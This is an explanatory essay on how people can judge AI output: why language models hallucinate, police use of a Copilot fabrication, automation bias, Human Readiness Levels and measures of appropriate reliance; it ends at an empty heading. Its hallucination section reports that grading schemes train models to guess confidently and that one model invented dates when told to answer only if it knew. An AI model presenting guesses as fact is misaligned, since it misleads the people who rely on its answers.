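# Human readiness for AI: the capacities people need to evaluate what AI models produce

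## Convincing answers that may be wrong

Human readiness for AI is the ability of people, in a given task and setting, to use an AI system's output well, including when that output is wrong. In the early 1980s, engineers and psychologists were already asking what happens to people who supervise a machine that nearly always works. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have extended this problem from control rooms to anyone with a phone. They answer questions on almost any subject in clear prose. Many of the answers are right and some are false, but readers can seldom tell which from the writing alone. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

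### How a model arrives at a false statement

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process has no built-in step that checks whether the text is true. Developers can add a web search or train the model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Both can help, but the model still generates the final answer through the same process.

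The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust it again so that its answers score well with human raters or on tests.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if the text contained no false statement at all. Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Where the model sorts badly, it must therefore also write badly, and the proof puts the rate of false output at roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes or more. (The bound is tightest when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and when the model's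 probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.)

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if the training text never mentions it. For such facts, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

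Post-training should teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model to score well on these tests train it to guess. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model would raise its average score by guessing only when it had a more than 90% chance of being right.

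According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training rewards a plausible made-up answer more than an admission of uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether a refusal counts as a failure. The answer makes little practical difference to users, because a model that refused that often would be of little use.

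### Why the usual signs of knowledge fail

Readers judge human writers by signs that tend to go with knowledge. Someone who writes fluently about a subject has probably spent time on it, and someone who gives an exact date has probably looked it up. Someone who is unsure will often hedge, because being caught making something up is embarrassing. Embarrassment does not deter a model. Grammar and tone are among the most frequent patterns in its training text, so it reproduces them equally well whether or not training fixed a fact firmly. Readers therefore cannot use grammar or tone to tell which facts the model learned well.

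Specific detail doesn't show that an answer is correct either. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, and they placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. None had the right title or year. A reader who saw only one of these answers could have mistaken it for a library record.

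Models carry some information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. These probabilities are useful, at least for questions of this kind, but the wording of an answer may not reflect them, and a model may sound equally sure at a probability of 30% and at 95%.

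Citations help only if the source exists and supports the claim. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that do not exist. It is harder to notice when a link is real but the page does not contain the stated fact. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, and found that about half contained facts their sources did not support. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 testers could not verify 56% of even the correct answers through the linked sources, up from 37% the previous October. Google says that the study has "serious holes". Even if the true figure is much lower, a link is weak evidence for a claim until someone has read the page.

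### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police had to justify keeping supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham, England. The force's 24 October report to the city's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, cited a match that never took place. It described this match, against West Ham United in the group stage of the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the UK.

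The chief inspector of constabulary investigated the affair at the Home Secretary's request. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) records an interviewee's account that the statement came from a Microsoft Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told both the inspector and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report. He later admitted in a letter to MPs that it had, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

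The error was easy to miss because the clubs and the competition are real and the sentence reads like an entry in a football almanac. But anyone who checked a fixture list would have caught it in minutes. Cooke found that the force had not put all of the report's material through its intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

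Computing's headline overstates Cooke's evidence by putting the AI error "behind" the ban. The advisory group first advised excluding the fans on 16 October, after an oral briefing in which the police did not mention the invented West Ham match. Cooke nevertheless believes that the commanders had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. The force also checked too little of the rest of the report. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies, none of which he traces to AI. Several exaggerate the fans' past violence, and he concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessments.

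### Uneven capability

When a person can do something hard, we can usually infer that they can do something easier. A mathematician who can solve research problems can also count the letters in a word. This inference is unreliable for language models. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The likely cause is that a model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its written reasoning, counts correctly.

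Letter counting is therefore a dated example, but models' abilities are still uneven in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In a current test of factual recall, described below, no model answers more than 68% of the questions correctly. A rare fact that appears only once in the training text can be hard for a model to reproduce, even if a person could easily look it up. A difficult proof, however, may use methods that appear in the training text many times.

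Reliability also varies by field. In an April 2026 edition of the same test, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models in six subject areas came from three laboratories, and it advised choosing a model based on its intended use. A user who has seen a model solve a hard equation has little evidence that a date it gives is correct.

### How often current models err

A model's error rate depends on the questions and on how readily it declines to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, measures how often models answer wrongly and how often they decline on factual questions in business, law, health, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, and software. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero, as in the original version (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This amounts to the scoring that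 Kalai and colleagues recommend, with the confidence threshold at 50%.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the user.

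The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but that figure does not show on its own how many questions the model got right. None of these numbers describes everyday use either, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that models had come to answer too easily, and a test of factual recall does not cover summaries, advice or arguments.

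Oumi's study comes closer to ordinary searching. The Miami Herald reports that, over 4,326 searches, Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. About one answer in eleven was still wrong in February. The questions came from SimpleQA, a standard industry test, so they are not a sample of what people type into a search box. The Decoder points out that the study also doesn't show whether users would have fared better with ordinary search results.

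Newer models seem to make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to provoke errors, and warns that error rates on them are much higher than in normal use.

### Automation bias

Research on automation suggests that people may become worse at catching errors as the errors become rarer. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. Early studies of it, by the psychologist Linda Skitka and others, dealt largely with aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring and advising in the cockpit.

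Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite other evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet in interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power after such an alert. People evidently do not predict well how they will respond to a faulty suggestion.

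Psychologists offer several explanations for overreliance on automated aids. People tend to take the easiest route to a decision, they assume the machine's analysis is better than their own, and they put in less effort when they share a task. Long experience of a reliable aid makes overreliance worse, an effect known as learned carelessness. Chatbots add a difficulty because their users usually have to look for contrary information, whereas pilots mostly had other instruments in view that could contradict an alert.

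### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

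Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored an automated plant for some years may be inexperienced when they have to take over. Knowledge of the process also fades without use, and operators develop it only through practice with feedback. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

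Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

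Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on a modest number of studies, and process control differs from reading text. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while someone who doubts an answer on a screen can usually stop and look it up. At the error rates above, a regular user who checks answers will also find mistakes far more often than an operator meets a breakdown. But Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and a language model's false statements read like its true ones. A reader generally needs some knowledge of the subject to doubt such a statement, and Bainbridge argues that this knowledge comes from doing the work that automation takes away.

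## What it means for people to be ready for AI

Bainbridge wrote about trained operators who each ran one kind of plant. Most people who use a chatbot have had no training in it, and they may ask it for a recipe and for legal advice on the same day. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that chatbot use therefore falls outside the conditions under which researchers studied automation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects those researchers found will persist, grow or change among chatbot users, who number nearly a billion by Pak and colleagues' estimate.

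Writers who ask whether people are ready for AI mean different things by "readiness". Engineers mean that a technology is fit for people to use. Psychologists usually mean that people are prepared to work with it, and policy analysts apply the word to whole countries.

### Technology that people can use

In the 1970s NASA created the Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1, for basic research, to 9, for equipment proven in use. They measure whether the equipment works, not whether its intended users can operate it.

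The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, shows why this matters. *The Human Touch* (Johns Hopkins APL, 2022) reports that the US Army designed it to hit its target 60% of the time, but that soldiers using the original design would have hit only 30% of the time. Firing it took 18 steps. *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) describes the loss as a kill probability "lower by 30%" in a missile the Army had already fielded, and refers to a 1986 newspaper story, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

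Judi See, an engineer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, led the work on a companion scale, the Human Readiness Levels. Hector Acosta had proposed the idea in 2010, and the American National Standards Institute approved the scale as a standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, in September 2021. Steelman and Handley's *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* groups the nine levels into three phases. At levels 1 to 3, specialists study what the intended users can do and set requirements for the design. At levels 4 to 6, they test prototypes under increasingly realistic conditions. At levels 7 to 9, they test the finished system with representative users in its real setting, then monitor it in use.

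Each human readiness level corresponds to the technology level with the same number. At level 4, for example, engineers test components in a laboratory while human factors specialists test mock-ups on parts of the user's task. The two ratings should rise together. A draft of the standard, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), converts any gap into a risk rating. Up to technology level 5, the risk is moderate if the human rating is one level behind, high if two, and very high if three or more. By technology level 7 the design is essentially frozen, so a lag of even one level counts as high risk. A human rating that is ahead of the technology rating is often harmless early on, because designers can test a mock-up of a screen before the software behind it exists.

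In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress required the Department of Defense to review the Human Readiness Level scale, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*. The department announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) that it had adopted the standard.

The case for the scale rests mostly on expert judgement. See reports that 26 designers and developers at Sandia said in interviews that the idea had value, and that a working group of 38 specialists tried the scale on three real-world scenarios. An Army contractor has since applied it to four software programs. This is decent evidence that practitioners find the scale useful, but it does not show that systems with higher ratings cause fewer accidents.

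The scale also assumes that developers know who will use a system and for what. Level 7 calls for tests across the full range of tasks, which the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could hardly list. The scale suits narrower AI systems better. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, add a technical and a social test to each level and illustrate them with a model that helps maintenance staff decide which repairs to do first. At level 1, for instance, developers would have to identify the maintenance records the model needs and study how engineers and managers interpret them.

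The draft standard explicitly excludes the "physical or mental readiness" of the people who operate the system, so even a perfect score would provide little information about them.

### People who are prepared to work with AI

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose five criteria that a military AI system should meet before anyone deploys it. The criteria are human readiness, alignment with commanders' intentions, evidence of reliable performance, governance and adequate data. Confusingly, they also call the first the "Human Readiness Level", although it covers much of what the engineering standard leaves out: whether users have had training, know how the system fails, trust it about as much as it deserves and have procedures for overriding it.

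Browne and Bailey suggest measuring readiness through exercises, surveys and simulations in which operators must respond correctly to the AI. They admit that assessment can be subjective, and that people often cannot train properly until the system is nearly finished. They make a reasoned case for their criterion but do not show that units meeting it make better decisions. Their proposal is meant for narrow systems with known operators, such as target recognition, where a commander can order everyone to train.

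*Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues (*Human Factors*, August 2026), is the broadest survey of research on the people themselves. It covers 192 articles, selected from 572 records dated 2010 to January 2026, and divides readiness into two levels. The first consists of teamwork skills, which are communication, coordination and adaptability. The second consists of trust calibration (matching trust to how reliable the system is) and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and thinking), which are capacities for regulating one's own judgement.

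Tremblay and colleagues consider the regulating capacities particularly critical, but find that researchers do not yet fully know how to measure them. The studies used such different methods that the review could reach few clear conclusions. Because it is a narrative review, Tremblay and colleagues weighed the literature by judgement and did not pool results to estimate how much each capacity helps. Their most promising idea, which is still only a suggestion, is that people and AI systems should train together.

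Mel Sellick, an applied psychologist who founded the Future Human Lab, starts from people's inner lives. In Pondering AI's *AI Literacy Is Not All We Need with Mel Sellick*, a podcast interview, she says that "literacy is about interfaces and readiness is about the interior". Her framework has three parts:

- Psychological readiness includes noticing when one is anxious or upset and reaching for the chatbot because of it.
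- Cognitive readiness includes forming a view before asking the AI, because it is hard afterwards to separate one's own ideas from the machine's.
- Relational readiness includes going to a colleague when that would serve better, and tolerating the disagreement that a colleague may bring.

Sellick says the three overlap and that she separates them mainly because researchers do. She also rejects what she calls the myth of the reasonable user, a person who is always calm and aware of their own biases at a screen. Real users have bad days, so their vulnerability changes with circumstances.

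Sellick's argument usefully corrects accounts that treat users as pure reasoners, but as evidence it is the weakest of the three. She mentions several studies in passing but cites no test of whether people strong in her three capacities catch more errors. Her advice to form a view first is plausible and easy to test. Some of her other claims, such as that agreeable chatbots make people less patient with one another, would need long studies to establish.

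### The readiness of countries and communities

National indices compare how well placed countries are to adopt AI. One of them, the AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses institutions. Yalim and Handley object that it does not show how people use AI systems, trust them or act on their output. That criticism is fair only if someone uses the index to learn about those things. A government deciding whether to invest in data or skills has good reason to compare countries. But a national score could not have shown whether anyone at West Midlands Police would check a fixture list before citing a match.

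Surveys can cover more specific problems. *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) asked 982 people, recruited online, to rate up to 17 challenges involving AI and robotics in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and cyber security. They scored each challenge from 1 to 5 for its significance, its complexity and the community's readiness to deal with it.

Because each person rated many challenges, Wang and colleagues could separate general optimists from people who thought a specific problem was well in hand. They modelled the readiness score that person *i* gave to challenge *j* as

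R<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

where μ is the overall average, u<sub>i</sub> is the person's general tendency to score high or low, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is whatever remains. The variance of u was 0.442 and that of ε was 0.919, so stable differences between people accounted for 0.442 / (0.442 + 0.919), or about 32%, of the variation. The other two thirds or so lay among individual answers. Some of that is real difference between challenges and some is noise, and this calculation cannot tell them apart.

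Another result suggests that differences between challenges matter. When people rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, they rated readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. But people who rated everything as complex did not systematically give lower readiness scores. A population average would not show this pattern.

The effect is small on a five-point scale, and Wang and colleagues note that they measured perceived preparedness and resources, not competence. Participants could rate their community as well prepared for AI in medicine even if most of its members would miss a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer. Participants also decided for themselves what "community" meant.

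### Literacy, trust, willingness and prompting

People often use readiness interchangeably with several related ideas, the closest being AI literacy. Duri Long and Brian Magerko defined AI literacy in 2020 as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, working with it effectively and using it as a tool. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition, but most include some critical judgement. Sellick's contrast between literacy and readiness therefore describes many literacy courses, which focus on the technology, better than it describes the concept of AI literacy.

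People carry AI literacy from one task to the next, but their readiness can change with the task. An AI-literate accountant knows that chatbots invent references, but she will still miss an invented reference in marine biology if she has no time to look it up. Literacy contributes to readiness but doesn't guarantee it.

Trust is an attitude that helps people when it matches how reliable the system is on the task in question. A mismatch leads people to reject correct answers because they trust the system too little, or to accept wrong ones because they trust it too much.

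Being willing to adopt AI is also different from being ready for it. Researchers have used the Technology Acceptance Model since the 1980s to predict whether people will use a technology, based on factors such as how useful and easy to use they think it is. The Technology Readiness Index, despite its name, measures a person's general inclination to embrace new technology. Wang and colleagues point out that someone may be happy to use an AI system and still think the people around them are poorly prepared to govern it. An enthusiast may also accept errors that a reluctant user might catch by checking each line.

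Skill at prompting, or writing instructions for a model, can improve an answer but does not show the user whether it is right. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai even when instructed to answer only if it knew the date. Good prompting still helps users who can judge the result.

### A working definition

These distinctions suggest that readiness depends on the person, the system, the task and the setting. A person is ready to the extent that they would reach a good enough result with the system, including when its output is wrong. The more harm a mistake would do, the better the result needs to be. Someone could be ready to use a chatbot to choose a film but not to choose a medicine.

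The word "would" matters in this definition because good results alone do not prove readiness. A user who believed every one of Google's AI Overviews in Oumi's February test would have been right 91% of the time, even with no ability to catch the errors.

Whether someone is ready depends on the person, the AI system, the task and the setting, and changing any one of these can change the answer. The person brings knowledge, effort and a state of mind. The system has its own error rate, and it may or may not decline to answer when the model is likely to be wrong. Tasks differ in their stakes and in how much time, knowledge and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right. The setting determines how long the person has, who can help and whether others welcome doubts.

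McDonald and Schweinsberg (2025), writing about psychologists and AI, treat readiness for work as dynamic and relational rather than as a fixed set of competencies. Aviation offers a practical precedent. Browne and Bailey note that pilots must certify on new systems even if they fly the old ones well.

Under this definition, nobody can earn a general, lifelong certificate of readiness for AI. A software update might make a person less ready even though they had forgotten nothing, for instance if the new version stopped flagging doubtful answers. That is inconvenient for employers and schools. But if the definition ignored the system, the person would count as equally ready before and after the update, which seems wrong.

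### Three test cases

A surgeon might read an AI summary of an employment contract. She is intelligent, used to making serious decisions and perhaps well informed about AI. The summary is clear and every sentence in it is true, but it omits a clause that bars her from working at any other hospital in the city for two years. Nothing in the summary looks wrong, so to notice the omission she would have to read the contract and know which clauses matter.

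On the working definition, the surgeon's readiness depends on the task. She is unready to decide from this summary whether to sign the contract. She may well be ready to use the same system to summarise a paper on an operation she performs, because she would notice a missing complication rate. She may even be ready to use it on the contract for a smaller task, such as finding where the notice period appears, because she can turn to that page and read it.

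The second case is a trained reviewer who must approve forty AI-written document summaries an hour, which gives her 90 seconds for each. Suppose that a proper check takes five minutes and that one summary in eleven contains an error, roughly the rate in Google's results. She will then receive three or four faulty summaries an hour. If she spends the hour properly checking twelve summaries chosen at random, she will catch about one of the errors. The other 28 summaries will go through unchecked, with two or three errors among them.

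This reviewer has the knowledge and may well be motivated. More training would help little unless it made her checks several times faster. Under the relational definition, she is unready at this pace but would be ready at twelve documents an hour. Other changes could also make her ready, such as a system that accurately marks the passages most likely to be wrong. If readiness depended only on the person, she would rate highly, and her employer could then blame her for the errors.

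The third person is a novice who cannot check the answer himself. He has just started at a small charity, and a chatbot tells him a donation qualifies for tax relief. He knows he doesn't know tax law, so he asks the charity's accountant before he acts. He will probably reach a good result even if the chatbot is wrong, so the definition counts him as ready.

The novice contributes an accurate sense of where his own knowledge stops, which the surgeon may lack. Some readers will still feel that the accountant is the one who is ready. They have a point, because the novice's readiness disappears if the accountant goes on leave, or if she answers by pasting his question into the same chatbot. But people already handle most specialised questions by consulting someone else, and a definition that required everyone to verify everything personally would leave almost nobody ready for anything outside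 their own field. The help must be available and independent of the AI, and he must seek it before he acts. If he has to consult the accountant about every answer, he is still safe, but the chatbot saves him very little.

### Is the notion too broad, or unfair to users?

Readiness is probably too broad to measure as a single quantity, because it covers knowledge, mood, software and office quotas. It becomes measurable once someone fixes the four terms. The reviewer's employer could place summaries with known errors in her normal queue, at the normal pace, and count how many she approves. It should also count the correct summaries she rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This is close to what engineers do at level 7 of the Human Readiness scale, when they test a finished system with representative users in its real setting.

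The objection is partly right. A result from one queue may not hold for another, and an organisation can run only so many trials, so it would have to choose the tasks where errors do most harm. General tests of individual skill are cheaper, but they leave out the setting in which people work. If a reviewer does badly, the count will not show why. To find out, researchers would need good measures of the underlying capacities, and Tremblay and colleagues say such measures are not yet fully available for trust calibration and metacognition.

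The other complaint is that talk of human readiness blames users for bad products. It can do so, as when a company whose chatbot invents legal cases discusses its customers' critical thinking instead of the chatbot's errors. Sellick herself says it is a mistake to put all of the onus on the individual, and wants developers to build in pauses and prompts for reflection. In Sandia National Laboratories' account, See says that in engineering, once a design is "set in stone", all that remains is to train the user.

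The relational definition makes it harder to assign this kind of blame, since a failure of readiness may lie in any of the four terms. It does not settle who should fix the failure, which depends partly on who controls the cause and how easily they could correct it. The reviewer cannot change her own quota, but her manager can. A developer who makes a model decline more often when it is likely to be wrong helps every user at once, whereas each user has to learn separately to spot the errors. Some of the work will still fall to users, because only they know what they intend to do with an answer. But before saying that users should have caught an error, a developer ought to have tested whether ordinary users can catch it with the time and knowledge they have.

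## When to accept, check or reject an AI's answer

A person who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, reject it or check it first. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer is underreliance, and accepting a wrong one is overreliance. Checking takes time or money, but it lets the person learn more before deciding.

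### Why the level of trust is a poor guide

How much people trust AI on average doesn't show whether they use it well. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two users each accept 80 of its answers, so their acceptance rate matches its accuracy. The first user accepts exactly the right answers and makes no mistakes. The second accepts answers at random, so on average she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones and rejects the other 16 right ones, which adds up to 32 mistakes.

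Questionnaires are even less informative, because people do not always act on their trust. Someone who distrusts a bank adviser may still follow the advice because it is the best on offer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed an AI's advice. High ratings can even go with bad decisions. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, the participants who most readily accepted biased advice made more errors and tended to find the advice more helpful.

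*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. It found three competing views of what to measure, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the review offers little evidence about professionals.

### Two measures and a hundred decisions

Counting how often people accept right answers doesn't reliably measure how well they judge an AI, because some of them had already reached the same answer themselves. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. The researchers count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right.

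The first measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. The second, relative self-reliance, is how often people kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both range from 0 to 100%.

Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions this way. "Perfect selection" in the table means always choosing the right answer when either the person or the AI has it.

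| First answers | Decisions | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| **Right answers** | **100** | **60** | **80** | **77** | **90** |

The person switched to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right, so relative AI reliance is 80%. They kept their own answer in 3 of the 10 cases where only they were right, so relative self-reliance is 30%. The AI's help raised their score from 60 to 77, but they would have scored 80 by accepting every AI answer.

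This person did worse than the AI alone, which might suggest that they should trust it more. But they also made seven errors of overreliance and only six of underreliance, which might suggest that they should trust it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition leads to such contradictions because it doesn't separate following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

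The person in the table followed the AI in 31 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who chose perfectly would have followed it in 30, so the amount of reliance was almost ideal. If the person had still followed it 31 times but chosen the cases as well as possible, the score would have been 89. Following the AI once too often lowered the score by one point, and choosing the wrong cases lowered it by twelve. General warnings to be sceptical would lower it further. If the person followed the AI half as often and chose the cases no better, the score would fall to about 68.

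(A perfect score of 90 assumes that the person could see enough to pick the right answer every time. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and that benchmark may be lower.)

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers concluded that people relied on the AI far too little but were good at recognising wrong advice. The second conclusion seems too generous. A self-reliance of 72% means that people switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases, almost the same as the 30% rate at which they switched to right advice. Participants were reluctant to change their minds whatever the AI advised, and there is little evidence in these figures that they could tell good advice from bad.

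When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%. This was a small improvement in telling right advice from wrong, and the increase in right switches was only just statistically significant. Other studies of explanations have been less encouraging. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples made people more willing to adopt right advice but less able to resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them. The explanations made people follow the AI more, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice.

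The two measures have limits. People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may defend it, whereas most chatbot users ask before they have formed a view. The measures also depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, so someone who accepts an answer that had a 95% chance of being right counts as having overrelied if it was wrong, even if accepting it was sensible.

### When a check is worth its cost

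At the moment of decision, the user does not know which answers are wrong. A user can still estimate whether a check is likely to pay for itself. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if an error gets through, *d* the chance that a check finds an existing error, and *c* the cost of the check. Accepting the answer unchecked loses *pL* on average. Checking costs *c* and still lets through a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so it loses *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper course when

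*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose an error would cost €2,000, a check costs €40 and checks find 60% of errors. If 5% of such answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × €2,000 × 0.6 = €60, which is more than it costs. If only 2% are wrong, it saves €24, so it is not worth making. A check breaks even when about 3.3% of answers are wrong. If an error would cost €10,000, a check saves €300 at the 5% error rate and €120 at the 2% rate, so it is worth making in both cases, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.7%.

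Users rarely know these quantities precisely, but they often only need to judge whether the error rate is clearly above or below the break-even point. The relevant rate is the model's error rate on the kind of question being asked, which may be far from its average on a public test. If no check is worth doing, the user should accept the AI's answer if it tends to be more reliable than their own on such questions, and otherwise reject it.

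A detection rate of 60% is realistic for some checks. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in scientific papers. Human experts can find fewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If 5% of answers were wrong and each error caused a loss of €2,000, a check would be worth €29, €41 or €55 at those detection rates. A check that cost €40 would lose money on two-point errors and barely break even on three-point errors, though smaller errors usually also do less harm.

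Checks also raise false alarms, which the simple rule leaves out. When researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that the AI checker had flagged in a separate set of papers, about one in six proved not to be a mistake. If a false alarm leads someone to discard a right answer or spend an hour investigating, that loss belongs on the same side of the rule as *c*. An error counts as found only if the user acts on it.

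A long answer can be likely to contain an error even when each of its claims is probably right. If an answer makes twenty independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so about 64% of such answers contain at least one error. A check that catches 60% of errors lowers the rate per claim to 2%, but about a third of the answers will still contain an error. Claims in a real text are seldom independent, because one misunderstood source can make several of them wrong. At the same average error rate, the errors would then be concentrated in fewer texts.

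### Do people and AI do better together?

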